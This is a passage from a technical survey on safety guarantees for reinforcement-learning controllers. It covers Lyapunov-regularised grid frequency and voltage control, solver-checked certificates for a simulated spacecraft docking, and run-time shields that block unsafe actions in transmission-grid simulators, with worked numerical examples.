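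Resistance is a more basic problem. Some of the power that leaves one bus is lost before it reaches the next, so the flows don't cancel, and nobody knows a general formula for a Lyapunov function in such a grid. Cui and Zhang (2021), in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, trained a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function. They then penalised the controller during training whenever its actions violated the Lyapunov conditions.

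About 99.9 percent of the states they sampled met the conditions, but this is not a proof. The remaining 0.1 percent are violations, and the states between the samples are unchecked. The figure also describes the grid under linear droop control, which they used when training the Lyapunov function, and not under the learned controller. Cui and Zhang use the function only to guide training and leave checking it over a whole region to future work. (*Spacecraft docking*, the next case, involves certificates that are learned and then checked. For grids, *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* (2026) combines a certified core region with probabilistic estimates outside it.)

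On the New England grid, the controller trained with the penalty nevertheless had a cost about 19 percent below that of linear droop control, compared with 14 percent for the one trained without it. In a test where the grid lost two lines after six seconds, the controller trained without the penalty failed to stabilise the grid, while the other two succeeded. The failed controller apparently had the same increasing shape as those in the 2020 study. If so, the simulated grid became unstable even though the controller had the right shape, because the model included losses that the theorem leaves out.

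### How far the frequency may fall

Stability is also less than what operators need. In temporal logic, it roughly means that for any tolerance ε, however small,

◇□(|ω − ω*| ≤ ε),

so the frequency eventually comes within ε of the equilibrium and stays there. A limit on the dip is a different formula, such as □(|ω| ≤ 0.5), which has to hold from the start. The controller that does nothing satisfies the first formula in the one-bus example and violates the second, since the frequency settles 0.6 hertz below nominal.

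With one bus, the frequency moves steadily towards ω* and never passes it. In a larger grid, buses swing against each other, and the frequency at one of them can dip well below ω* before they settle. Because V cannot rise, its starting value limits the dip. But that limit depends on the disturbance and the grid's parameters, and Cui and colleagues do not compare it with any operating limit. They only include the largest deviation in the training objective, which favours small deviations but does not guarantee them.

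Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, impose an explicit frequency limit of 59.5 hertz in a small grid of diesel generators and wind turbines. They compute the best responses to many disturbances with an optimisation program that enforces the limit, then train a neural network to imitate those responses. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but it also produces a learned controller with a stability proof. The proof uses a Lyapunov function for a simplified linear model with four state variables, and training searches for the network and the function together.

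In a detailed simulation, a sudden imbalance of 0.75 megawatts took the frequency down to about 59.35 hertz without the controller and about 59.5 hertz with it. The stability proof does not cover the frequency limit. Only the optimisation program enforces it, and the network copies the program's answers imperfectly. In the simplified model, some trajectories went slightly below the limit. Kamal and colleagues reply that such brief violations typically do not trigger the relays that disconnect customers, and that training with a stricter limit could allow for the errors. However, guaranteeing the original limit this way would require knowing how large the errors can get, which the stability proof does not establish. The proof also leaves out a step in the simulated controller, which sets very small signals to zero.

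### Returning to the nominal frequency

Primary control stops the frequency from falling but usually doesn't return it to nominal. In the one-bus example, it settles 0.2 hertz too low. Jiang and colleagues extended the method to secondary control. Their controller keeps a running total s of past deviations, which rises while the frequency is too low, and the power it supplies is an increasing function of s. The grid can therefore settle only at the nominal frequency. In the example, the inverter would eventually supply all 6 missing megawatts.

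With several buses, many combinations of outputs would restore the frequency. To find the cheapest, each controller also compares its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit of power) with those of its neighbours in a communication network and adjusts s until all the marginal costs are equal. This requires the cost functions at different buses to have the same shape up to a scaling factor.

The function from s to power is again a stacked network, which reinforcement learning can shape freely as long as the function stays increasing. Jiang and colleagues prove that the grid converges to the cheapest equilibrium at the nominal frequency. This guarantee is asymptotic, so unlike the exponential one, it sets no minimum speed of convergence. It makes the same assumptions of lossless lines and fixed voltages.

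In a simulation of the New England grid, the load rose by 300 megawatts at each of three buses. The frequency returned to nominal and the marginal costs became equal. The frequency also dipped less than it did without the added control, though this is a weaker test than the 2020 comparison with optimised droop control.

Yu, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation*, derive a similar controller from an optimisation problem and allow a wider range of cost functions. They prove convergence from any starting state, with no limit on the angles. This guarantee is broader than the earlier ones, but it depends on replacing sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) with θᵢ − θⱼ in the swing equation. In the resulting model, the pull between two connected buses keeps growing with the angle between them, so the model leaves out the danger beyond 90 degrees.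 The replacement is accurate for small angle differences, but a severe disturbance can produce large ones.

In their simulation, the learned controller settled in 4.4 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for a linear version of the same design. Its largest deviation was 6 percent smaller and its cost 8 percent lower. Yu and colleagues also prove that the frequency converges exponentially if a certain measure of past deviations stays finite over an infinitely long run. They acknowledge that training can't fully establish this condition because it uses finite runs.

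### Voltage control and tests outside simulation

The same approach works for voltage in local distribution grids. Inverters can raise or lower the voltage by changing their reactive power, which flows back and forth between source and load without delivering net energy. In most earlier work, each controller used only its own voltage and had to reduce its reactive power as that voltage rose. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, prove that it is enough for the controllers to have this property collectively. For any two sets of voltages v and v′, with φᵢ as the output of controller i, the condition is

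Σᵢ (φᵢ(v) − φᵢ(v′))(vᵢ − vᵢ′) ≤ 0.

A single controller may break the rule if the others make up for it. This lets controllers use measurements from other buses, over whatever communication links exist.

These controllers act in steps, so their steepness matters. At each step, a controller moves a fraction ε of the way to its new target, and the theorem requires

ε < 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²),

where L measures how steep the controllers are and ‖X‖ how strongly reactive power affects voltage in the grid. If L‖X‖ is 2, for instance, each step may cover less than 40 percent of the distance. The theorem therefore rules out the kind of overcorrection that the frequency theorem ignores. In exchange, engineers need to know something about the grid.

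Yuan and colleagues prove global stability for linearised power flow equations. For the original nonlinear equations, this implies stability only near the equilibrium, and they leave the size of the stable region to future work. They trained the controllers by supervised learning and tested them in a simulation of the microgrid at the University of California, San Diego, using campus data.

Learned voltage control without a guarantee has a mixed record against the simple droop rule. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning on power systems, includes a test with tightened voltage limits. Plain reinforcement learning reduced violations by 44 percent compared with no control, and droop control reduced them by 32 percent. Reinforcement learning that penalised violations during training reduced them by only 9 percent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation*,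 Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found that their controller for electric-car charging hubs performed about as well as droop control under normal conditions. Under heavy overload, its voltage recovery was within 10 percent of the droop controller's.

All the tests of provably stable controllers described above took place in simulation. *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2023) tests a reinforcement learning controller with physical devices connected to a simulated grid, which adds some real equipment without putting customers at risk. A similar test would expose a frequency controller to real measurement delays and inverter behaviour, though the line losses and the other generators would still be simulated.

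## Spacecraft docking: certificates checked by a solver

Grid researchers could prove stability by hand because one simple property of each controller was enough to guarantee it. For most control tasks, nobody knows such a property. An alternative is to train a second neural network as a certificate and check it with a solver. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does this for a simulated spacecraft, the deputy, that has to dock with another, the chief.

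### A speed limit that depends on distance

The task comes from a US Air Force research programme on learned control of satellites. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, list 11 safety requirements for a deputy, which the team first derived from a hazard analysis. One of them is "The deputy shall decrease its speed as it approaches the chief," which reduces the risk if something breaks. The specification for it is

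□(√(ẋ² + ẏ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)),

where x and y give the deputy's position relative to the chief in metres, ẋ and ẏ are its velocities, and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief orbits the Earth. The limit is about 0.51 metres per second at a distance of 150 metres and 0.2 at the chief.

The formula departs from the requirement's literal wording by capping the speed but letting the deputy accelerate towards the chief while it stays under the cap. A deputy that starts at rest has to accelerate to reach the chief. Hobbs and colleagues report that the formal reading of their requirements varied with the software and the use case. This model can't express several of the other requirements, such as limiting fuel use and not pointing sensitive sensors at the Sun, because it doesn't represent fuel or orientation.

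The deputy must also arrive, which here means reaching a square 0.7 metres wide around the chief. The environment model is a standard linear approximation of motion near an orbiting object, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + Fₓ/12, ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/12.

The deputy has a mass of 12 kilograms. At each time step, the policy reads the position and velocity and sets each thrust, Fₓ and F_y, to a value between −1 and 1 newton.

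### Progress over several steps

The most direct proof would follow the policy until the deputy docks. Docking takes about 50 steps or more in simulation, and the solver would need a copy of the network for each step. In a companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues tried k-induction instead. Ordinary induction proves that a property always holds by showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. In k-induction, the solver may assume that the property has held for k steps in a row when it checks the next one, which can make a proof possible when assuming it for a single step is not enough.

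To prove progress, the researchers looked for a number of steps k after which either the deputy's distance |x| + |y| or its speed |ẋ| + |ẏ| has fallen by at least a fixed amount. If this holds from every state, the deputy must eventually get closer, because its speed can't keep falling forever. They considered positions up to 25 metres from the chief along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second, and split this space into 71 regions. Marabou, a solver that extends Reluplex, proved the property in all of them, with k between 1 and 12. The median region took under two seconds and the slowest took 72 minutes.

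This does not prove that the deputy docks, since it could come closer and then drift away. The researchers would also have to show that a deputy moving towards the chief keeps making progress, which they left to future work.

Even this partial result required a new policy. The original one had two layers of 256 tanh neurons, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every k the researchers tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started about 0.7 metres from the chief and moved steadily away for many steps before turning round. They therefore cut the layers to 20 ReLU neurons each, began training runs within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150, and rewarded reductions in |x| + |y|. They also removed the current speed and the speed limit from the policy's inputs. Under the new policy, the deputy flew almost straight to the chief from the same starting point.

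### Conditions on a certificate

A certificate avoids long trajectories altogether. A barrier certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies three conditions, for some thresholds β < α:

1. V ≤ β at every starting state.
2. V ≥ α at every unsafe state.
3. If V ≤ β at one state, then V ≤ β at the next.

The first state has V ≤ β, and by the third condition so does every later state. Unsafe states have V ≥ α > β, so the system never reaches one.

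A reach-while-avoid certificate also proves that the system reaches the goal. It strengthens the third condition to require that, at every state outside the goal where V ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least a fixed amount ε > 0. (The grid's Lyapunov function also falls along every trajectory, but towards an equilibrium rather than into a goal region.) Until the system reaches the goal, V is at most β − tε after t steps, so the system stays safe as before. If V also has a lower bound m, it can't fall forever, so the system must reach the goal within (β − m)/ε steps. The conditions do not restrict what happens after that, so the guarantee ends when the deputy docks.

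Each condition involves at most one step, so the solver needs only one copy of the policy and two copies of the certificate, one for the current state and one for the next.

### A certificate by hand

Suppose the deputy moves only along a line, and at each step the policy closes a fifth of the gap d, so the next gap is 0.8d. The deputy starts at most 5 metres away, counts as docked when d ≤ 0.35, and must always stay less than 6 metres away. Let β = 1 and α = 1.2.

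Suppose also that training used only the points d = 2, 3, 4 and 5 and produced the candidate V = (d − 1)²/16. V is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1.56 at every unsafe state, and it falls at all four training points.

| Gap now | Gap after one step | V now | V after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5625 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0025 |

V rises in the last row, so a solver could find that row as a counterexample. The candidate is the wrong function, since the policy does bring the deputy closer from d = 1, as it does from everywhere else.

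Once the training points include d = 1, the next candidate might be V = d/5. It is at most 1 at the start and at least 1.2 at every unsafe state. Each step lowers V by 0.04d, which is more than 0.014 anywhere outside the goal. Since V is never negative, the deputy docks within 1/0.014, or about 71, steps. It actually needs at most 12, so the certificate proves that the deputy docks but greatly overestimates how long it takes.

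### Training and checking in a loop

Mandal and colleagues automated this procedure, which computer scientists call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train a policy with reinforcement learning.
2. Train the policy and a certificate network together until no sampled state violates a condition.
3. Use Marabou to search for any state that does.
4. If it finds one, add points near that state to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that there is none, stop.

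They add several nearby points so that the networks learn to behave well around the counterexample and not just at it. Because the loop trains both networks, the verified policy differs from the one that reinforcement learning first produced. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the general method for neural barrier certificates as training on samples followed by formal verification. Some versions compress the trained certificate before checking it.

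The policy had two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate had two of 30. Marabou can't handle the curved speed limit directly, so the researchers replaced it with a slightly stricter one made of straight pieces. They also counted any position more than 1 metre outside the starting square as unsafe, to keep the deputy from drifting away.

Ordinary reach-while-avoid certificates almost never passed the solver's check, so the researchers added a filter. This code sets V to −10 in the goal and 1.2 in every unsafe state, and uses the network for all other states. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, and the network has less to learn. The solver must still check that no step from a state with V ≤ β leads directly to an unsafe state.

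Chaining certificates together extends the method to larger regions. The first policy docks from a small square. The second starts from a larger square, and its goal is any state where the first certificate's value is at most β, because the first policy can take over safely from there. A simple program uses the certificates to decide when to switch policies, so the certificates have to run on the spacecraft too.

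For each starting square, the table shows how many of five trials succeeded within the limit of 12 hours per trial, and the average time of the successful ones.

| Starting positions along each axis | Ordinary certificate | With filter | Chain of filtered certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 m | 1 of 5 (3.0 h) | 5 of 5 (1.4 h) | not tried |
| −2 to 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (1.9 h) | not tried |
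| −3 to 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (1.8 h) | 5 of 5 (2.6 h, 2 stages) |
| −5 to 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (2.7 h, 3 stages) |
| −11 to 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5 (7.7 h, 5 stages) |

The chains look somewhat better in this table than they were in practice, because their success rates apply only to the last stage and their times include only the fastest trial of each earlier stage. The chain for 11 metres began with a 3-metre certificate that had failed in three of five trials.

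### Limits of the guarantee

A starting square that extends 11 metres in each direction covers less than 1 percent of the area within 150 metres of the chief, where the original task begins. Across that square, the speed limit ranges only from 0.20 to 0.23 metres per second, so the proof hardly tests the part of the requirement about slowing down.

The guarantee also requires the deputy to start either at rest or in a moving state where V ≤ β. An engineer can evaluate V to check whether a given moving state qualifies, but Mandal and colleagues do not report how large the set of qualifying moving states is.

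The guarantee of arrival is also weak. They set ε to 10⁻⁷, which makes the conditions easier to meet. If V never falls below −10, a single certificate guarantees arrival only within 11/10⁻⁷, or 110 million, steps, which is about three and a half years at one step per second. In simulation, policies with 16 or 32 neurons per layer docked after 50 to 59 steps on average. Such a small ε also leaves little room for rounding error, since ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic has errors of about the same size for numbers near 1.

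The search for a certificate can fail even when the policy is safe. The certificate network may be too small, the training may have gone badly or the solver may have run out of time. Much also depends on chance. On the 3-metre square, two trials succeeded and three failed. Simulation is a better way to find bad policies. Mandal and colleagues ran seven networks of different sizes, before any certificate training, through 4,000 simulated dockings each. Six docked in at least 99 percent of runs, but the share of runs without a speed violation ranged from 5 to 100 percent, and larger networks were not consistently safer.

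The method also requires exact knowledge of the dynamics. The proof assumes perfect measurements, thrusters that respond instantly and a constant mass of 12 kilograms, although a real deputy gets lighter as it burns fuel. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most methods for training a barrier certificate and a policy together assume full knowledge of the system. Marzari and colleagues conclude that certificates shift the burden of verification but don't remove it, because someone still has to verify a neural network and justify the model. Hobbs and colleagues call the docking proof state of the art, but say it also shows that current methods are limited to small numbers of inputs and actions and fairly simple dynamics.

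### Random disturbances

If thrusters sometimes misfire, no certificate may exist that falls at every step. It can be enough that V falls on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use a function that satisfies four conditions, for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

- V ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
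- V ≥ λ at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the goal where V ≤ λ, the expected value of V after the next step is lower by at least ε.

Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a supermartingale. The conditions imply that

P(the system reaches an unsafe state before the goal) ≤ 1/λ.

We can see why by stopping the process as soon as it reaches the goal or V reaches λ. V starts at no more than 1 and falls on average, so its expected value when the process stops is at most 1. If V reaches λ with probability p, that expected value is also at least pλ, so pλ ≤ 1.

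In the one-dimensional example, suppose that each step shrinks the gap to 0.8d with probability 0.9, but a misfire increases it to 1.2d with probability 0.1. The old certificate, V = d/5, still falls on average, to 0.84V. But it is only 1.2 at 6 metres, so the bound on the probability of failure is a useless 83 percent. A steeper function does better. With V = (d/5)¹², the expected value after one step is

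(0.9 × 0.8¹² + 0.1 × 1.2¹²)V ≈ 0.953V,

and V is about 8.9 at 6 metres, which gives a bound of 11.2 percent. The true probability from 5 metres is just over 10 percent, because a single misfire on the first step is enough. An even steeper function, with an exponent of 13, would no longer fall on average.

Žikelić and colleagues prove a tighter bound by also considering how many steps V needs to climb from 1 to λ. If each step reduces the expected value to at most γV, and the climb takes at least N steps, the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. In the example, N is only 1, so the bound improves slightly, to 10.7 percent. It improves much more when V can change only a little at each step.

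Žikelić and colleagues' method splits a task into a graph in which each edge leads from one region to another while avoiding unsafe states. It trains a policy and a certificate for an edge only when needed, then combines the policies along a path. The guarantee weakens as stages are added, so if each of five stages succeeds with a probability of at least 95 percent, the whole path is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of only 77 percent. Mandal and colleagues' chains avoid this loss because each stage is certain to succeed in the model. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a simulated route through nine rooms with random disturbances. The method still requires knowing the dynamics and the probabilities of the disturbances.

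### Systems that remain too large

Current tools still cannot verify the original docking network. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six reachability tools on the ARCH competition's 2025 problems, converted to discrete time. In the docking problem, the deputy starts 70 to 106 metres from the chief along each axis and must keep to the speed limit for 40 seconds. Two of the tools don't support tanh networks, and the other four could not prove that the deputy keeps to the limit. The deputy has only four state variables and its motion is linear, so the difficulty comes mainly from following a network with two layers of 256 neurons through 40 decisions.

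Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, proved six of the eight problems whose specifications appear to hold, one more than CORA. The largest of these six have six state variables. CLIPPER took half a second to prove that a car keeps a safe distance when the vehicle ahead brakes, and 3.5 seconds for a problem about controlling the rotation of a rigid body. No tool proved the discrete-time version of the quadrotor problem, which has 12 state variables.

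These tools follow trajectories for a limited time, so their results do not replace a certificate, whose guarantee has no time limit. But *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that the solvers that check certificates scale poorly to deep networks.

Some researchers therefore reduce the neural network's role. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the same docking dynamics, but a classical linear controller steers the deputy and the network only adds a correction. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses no network on board. A language model proposes numbers for a linear controller and a quadratic certificate, a verifier checks the conditions, and a selection step favours the candidates with the best proved results. One of these results is an upper bound on the docking time.

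## Transmission grid operation: blocking unsafe actions at run time

A transmission grid, which carries power between regions at high voltage, can have hundreds of lines and far more combinations of switch settings than any solver can search, whereas the spacecraft in the docking proofs has four state variables. Researchers who want to use reinforcement learning on grids often leave the policy unverified and add a shield, a component that checks each action just before it takes effect. The shield lets safe actions through and replaces those that could lead to a violation.

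### What operators do about an overloaded line

A transmission line heats up as it carries more power, so every line has a thermal limit. A line's loading, ρ, is its power flow divided by that limit, and the line is overloaded when ρ exceeds 1. A sustained overload can damage the line or disconnect it. When a line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too.

Control-room operators can respond by changing the grid's topology, the way its parts are connected. At a substation with two buses, they can move some lines, generators and loads from one bus to the other, which reroutes the power. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) describes this as almost free, since it only takes a remote switch. Operators can also order fossil-fuel plants to change their output (redispatch) or wind and solar farms to produce less (curtailment), but they must then pay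 for the extra fuel and compensate the producers.

Changing the grid's topology is a cheap remedy, but the right change is hard to choose. Even a substation with two generators, one load and four lines has 55 possible switching actions, and a large substation can have more than 65,000 configurations. No known method finds the best topology for a large grid in reasonable time.

RTE, the French grid operator, built a simulator called Grid2Op for this problem. It became the basis of the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, in which entrants submit programs to keep a simulated grid running. Entrants chose their own inputs and small sets of actions, which made the results hard to compare. Marchesini and colleagues, some of whom work for grid operators in France, Britain and Germany, therefore designed RL2Grid, a set of 39 standard tasks on grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations.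 Each task lasts a simulated month, in steps of five minutes. Lines go out of service for maintenance and, in some tasks, without warning.

### RL2Grid's constraints and baseline results

RL2Grid has two formal constraints. One concerns load shedding (failing to meet demand) and islanding (part of the grid becoming cut off from the rest). At each step t, its cost is

C(t) = L(t) + I(t),

where L is 1 if generation falls short of demand and I is 1 if an island exists. The cost has to be zero at every step, so this is an ordinary safety property, □(L = 0 ∧ I = 0).

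The other constraint limits overloads. Each step adds to a running total the number of overloaded lines plus the number that the simulator has disconnected to protect them. The simulator disconnects a line after more than two steps of overload. The total over the month must stay below a fixed budget τ. This constraint is weaker than □(ρ ≤ 1) because it allows some overloads.

The usual training algorithms weaken it further because they limit only the expected total cost. In principle, this makes no difference for load shedding and islanding, where the budget is zero, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But a policy can keep its average number of overloads within the budget and still far exceed that budget in some months.

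Marchesini and colleagues tested three standard learning algorithms on the topology tasks, using the easiest set of actions. They also added rules based on what operators do, such as leaving the grid alone while every line is below 95 percent of its limit. The table shows the best average share of the month that the grid survived.

| Grid | Learning alone | With operators' rules |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
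| 36 substations, maintenance and unexpected outages | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 118 substations, maintenance, unexpected outages and batteries | 0.07 | 0.28 |

Even the best result on a larger grid was less than nine days of survival. Policies that controlled generation instead of topology did no better, surviving at most a quarter of the month. Training was limited to 48 hours, which may have lowered some of these results, especially those with the operators' rules, because the rules slowed training.

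With the constraints added to training, the algorithm failed to learn effective control on the smallest grid. It still often exceeded the limits, and its overloads were more severe than those of the unconstrained policies. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to optimise. Failures like this are the usual argument for enforcing a requirement separately from training.

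### Safety as a game

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build a shield that guarantees safety indefinitely. It treats control as a game between the controller and its environment. In each round, the controller picks an action and the environment then responds, for example with a rise in demand or a broken line. The environment wins if the system ever enters an unsafe state. A controller that wins against a hostile environment is also safe in any other environment that follows the same rules.

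The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Look at each unmarked state. If the environment has, for every action available there, some response that leads to a marked state, mark this state too.
3. Repeat until a full pass marks nothing new.

The states left unmarked form the winning region, W. The shield permits an action in a state only if every response to it leads to a state in W.

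The guarantee follows by induction. If the system is in W, at least one action keeps it there, because otherwise step 2 would have marked the state. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state and every state after it are also in W, which contains no unsafe states. The shield also blocks no more actions than this guarantee requires, since any action it blocks could take the system to a state where the environment can force a failure.

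For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, W contains only the states from which the car can still stop in time. The safe envelopes in the aircraft proofs are closely related to W, but engineers checked the finished network against them in advance, whereas a shield applies the check while the system runs. The guarantee therefore holds for any policy, including one that is still learning or newly retrained.

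A post-shield replaces unsafe actions after the policy has chosen them, while a pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. In a simulated delivery task, Könighofer and colleagues used a pre-shield to protect a drone from a second drone that tried to hit it. The protected drone never collided, even in training, and learned the task much faster than an unprotected one.

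### An action that is safe only for now

Suppose a small gas plant and one transmission line with a limit of 100 megawatts supply a town. The line carries whatever demand the plant does not meet. Every five minutes, demand may rise or fall by 10 megawatts or stay the same, but it never exceeds 130 megawatts. The controller can hold the plant's output or raise it by 5 megawatts. The policy favors holding because gas is expensive.

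Demand is now 80 megawatts and the plant produces 5, so the line carries 75. If demand rises, the line will carry 85 megawatts if the controller holds the plant's output steady, or 80 if the controller raises it. Both loads are well under the limit, so a check that looks one step ahead permits both actions, even though it allows for the worst possible change in demand.

To see which states are really safe, start from the worst case. At a demand of 130, the plant must produce at least 30 megawatts. Demand d can reach that level in (130 − d)/10 steps, and the plant can add 5 megawatts in each of them. So the present output g is enough only if

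g + 5 × (130 − d)/10 ≥ 30, or g ≥ d/2 − 35.

This inequality describes W. At a demand of 80, the plant needs to produce 5 megawatts, which it does. If the controller holds and demand rises to 90, the plant needs to produce 10 but produces only 5. From there, steadily rising demand overloads the line whatever the controller does. The shield therefore blocks "hold" and permits only "raise".

The table shows how both filters behave as demand keeps rising. The policy holds the plant's output steady whenever the filter allows it. Once the one-step check finds no safe action, the controller raises the output anyway. All values are in megawatts.

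| Minutes | Demand | Plant, one-step check | Line, one-step check | Plant, shield | Line, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 5 | 75 | 5 | 75 |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 85 | 10 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 15 | 85 |
| 15 | 110 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| 20 | 120 | 15 | **105** | 25 | 95 |
| 25 | 130 | 20 | **110** | 30 | 100 |

The one-step check first blocks an action at minute 10, when holding would take the line to 105. That is too late to prevent an overload, because even if the controller had raised the output at every step from minute 5 onwards, the line would have overloaded at minute 25.

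The shield's caution costs money on days when demand stays flat, because the plant burns gas to prepare for a peak that doesn't come. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that treating unlikely events like likely ones can be too conservative. Sometimes this approach leaves no winning region, for instance if every sensor might fail at once.

Their alternative is a probabilistic shield, which permits an action if the system could afterwards keep the chance of failure within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. The policy does not have to act that safely afterwards, so its actual chance of failure over those steps can exceed ε. Suppose a risky action fails 10 percent of the time, a safe alternative always exists, and ε is 10 percent over four steps. The shield permits the risky action at every step, because the policy could choose the safe alternative from then on. A policy that takes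 the risk all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

### A filter that simulates one step

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) applies run-time blocking to Grid2Op, a power grid simulator. The policy can disconnect a single line or do nothing. Before each action takes effect, a filter simulates it for one step and blocks it if any line's loading would exceed 0.98. Malik trained all the policies on a grid with 14 substations and capped each test run at 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours at five minutes per step. In one set of tests, a line went out of service. Malik also tested a two-level design, in which the policy proposes broader changes to the topology and a lower layer checks and carries them out.

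| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | none |
| Normal operation | Policy with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Normal operation | "Random safe" | 102.1 | 0.96 | not reported |
| Line outage | Policy alone | 50.4 | 1.21 | none |
| Line outage | Policy with filter | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
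| Line outage | Two-level policy with filter | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The filter tripled average survival after an outage, but each average comes from only 20 or 30 runs, and Malik gives no error bars.

The results contradict Malik's stronger claim that safety is a hard invariant, which holds however good or bad the policy is. The "random safe" runs, which appear to have used random actions that passed the filter, lasted only 102 steps on average, so survival depended heavily on the policy. After an outage, the filtered policy's peak loading averaged 1.14, well above the limit. The outage itself may have caused some of those overloads before the filter could act, but a safety invariant is of little use to a grid operator if it doesn't hold during outages.

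The filter's design explains why. A set of states is invariant only if every state in it has an action that keeps the grid in the set. The set of states in which no line is overloaded is not invariant. In the town example, the line is exactly at its limit at minute 15, and every action may overload it. Malik's grid model also includes a term for disturbances (outages and changes in demand), but the filter's formula leaves it out and simulates the next step from only the current state and the proposed action.

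The fallback is another weak point. In the main text, the filter replaces a vetoed action with the most similar safe one, but in the appendix it replaces the action with doing nothing. Doing nothing can be the worst choice when demand is rising, and the procedure as described does not check whether it is safe. A shield built from a safety game avoids this problem while the system stays in W, because every state in W has at least one permitted action.

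In the outage test, the two-level policy survived every run, but the filter intervened only once every four runs on average. The policy therefore seems mostly responsible for the result. Malik did not report an outage test of that policy without the filter, so we don't know how much the filter contributed. On a larger grid not used in training, all four versions lasted the full 200 steps, including the one with neither a filter nor a second level.

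### Grids too large for a game

One can reasonably argue that nobody could solve the safety game for a real grid, whereas a simulation takes a fraction of a second. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, but the 186 lines in RL2Grid's largest grids give 2¹⁸⁶ (about 10⁵⁶) combinations if each line can be on or off, before counting busbars, demand or generation. A one-step check needs only a simulator, and the computation grows with the number of actions it tries.

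The advantage shrinks quickly as the check looks further ahead. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) found that an exhaustive one-step search took an average of 184 milliseconds per step on a grid with 36 substations and 66,978 possible actions. That is a small fraction of a five-minute interval. But trying every pair of consecutive actions would take 66,978 times as long, or nearly three and a half hours, even without considering disturbances. In the town, a search would have to look five steps ahead to detect the danger in the first "hold".

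Dogoulis and Cordy trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading after each action, so that the policy chooses from only the 512 most promising ones. This cut the time per step to less than a millisecond and kept about 95 percent of the reward. The network still predicts only one step, and its predictions can be wrong, so it speeds up the search but adds no guarantee.

Other researchers have lengthened the lookahead. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) uses a video game simulator to search a limited number of moves ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that simulates 15 steps ahead in a learned model of the environment, and proposes adding a learned estimate of the danger beyond the last simulated step. That can catch slow-building failures like the town's, but the guarantee then depends on the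 learned model and estimate, and no one has proved either correct.

A search that covers every disturbance for k steps guarantees safety for k steps. It can guarantee safety for longer if each simulated future ends in a state already known to be permanently safe. In the town example, any state in which the plant produces at least 30 megawatts would qualify. Finding such states for a whole grid is difficult, but finding all of W may be harder. Malik lists multi-step prediction as future work, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay.

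Even small shields can be slow to run. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained policies to steer around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world. A shield removed the few remaining collisions from the five best policies. It changed at most 11 percent of the actions but made each policy 31 to 40 times slower. Corsi and colleagues therefore verify the policy in advance, region by region, and switch the shield on only where that proof fails.

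Like every other proof, a shield's guarantee applies to a model, which may differ from the real system. Könighofer and colleagues point out that if the model treats a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the system enter it.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

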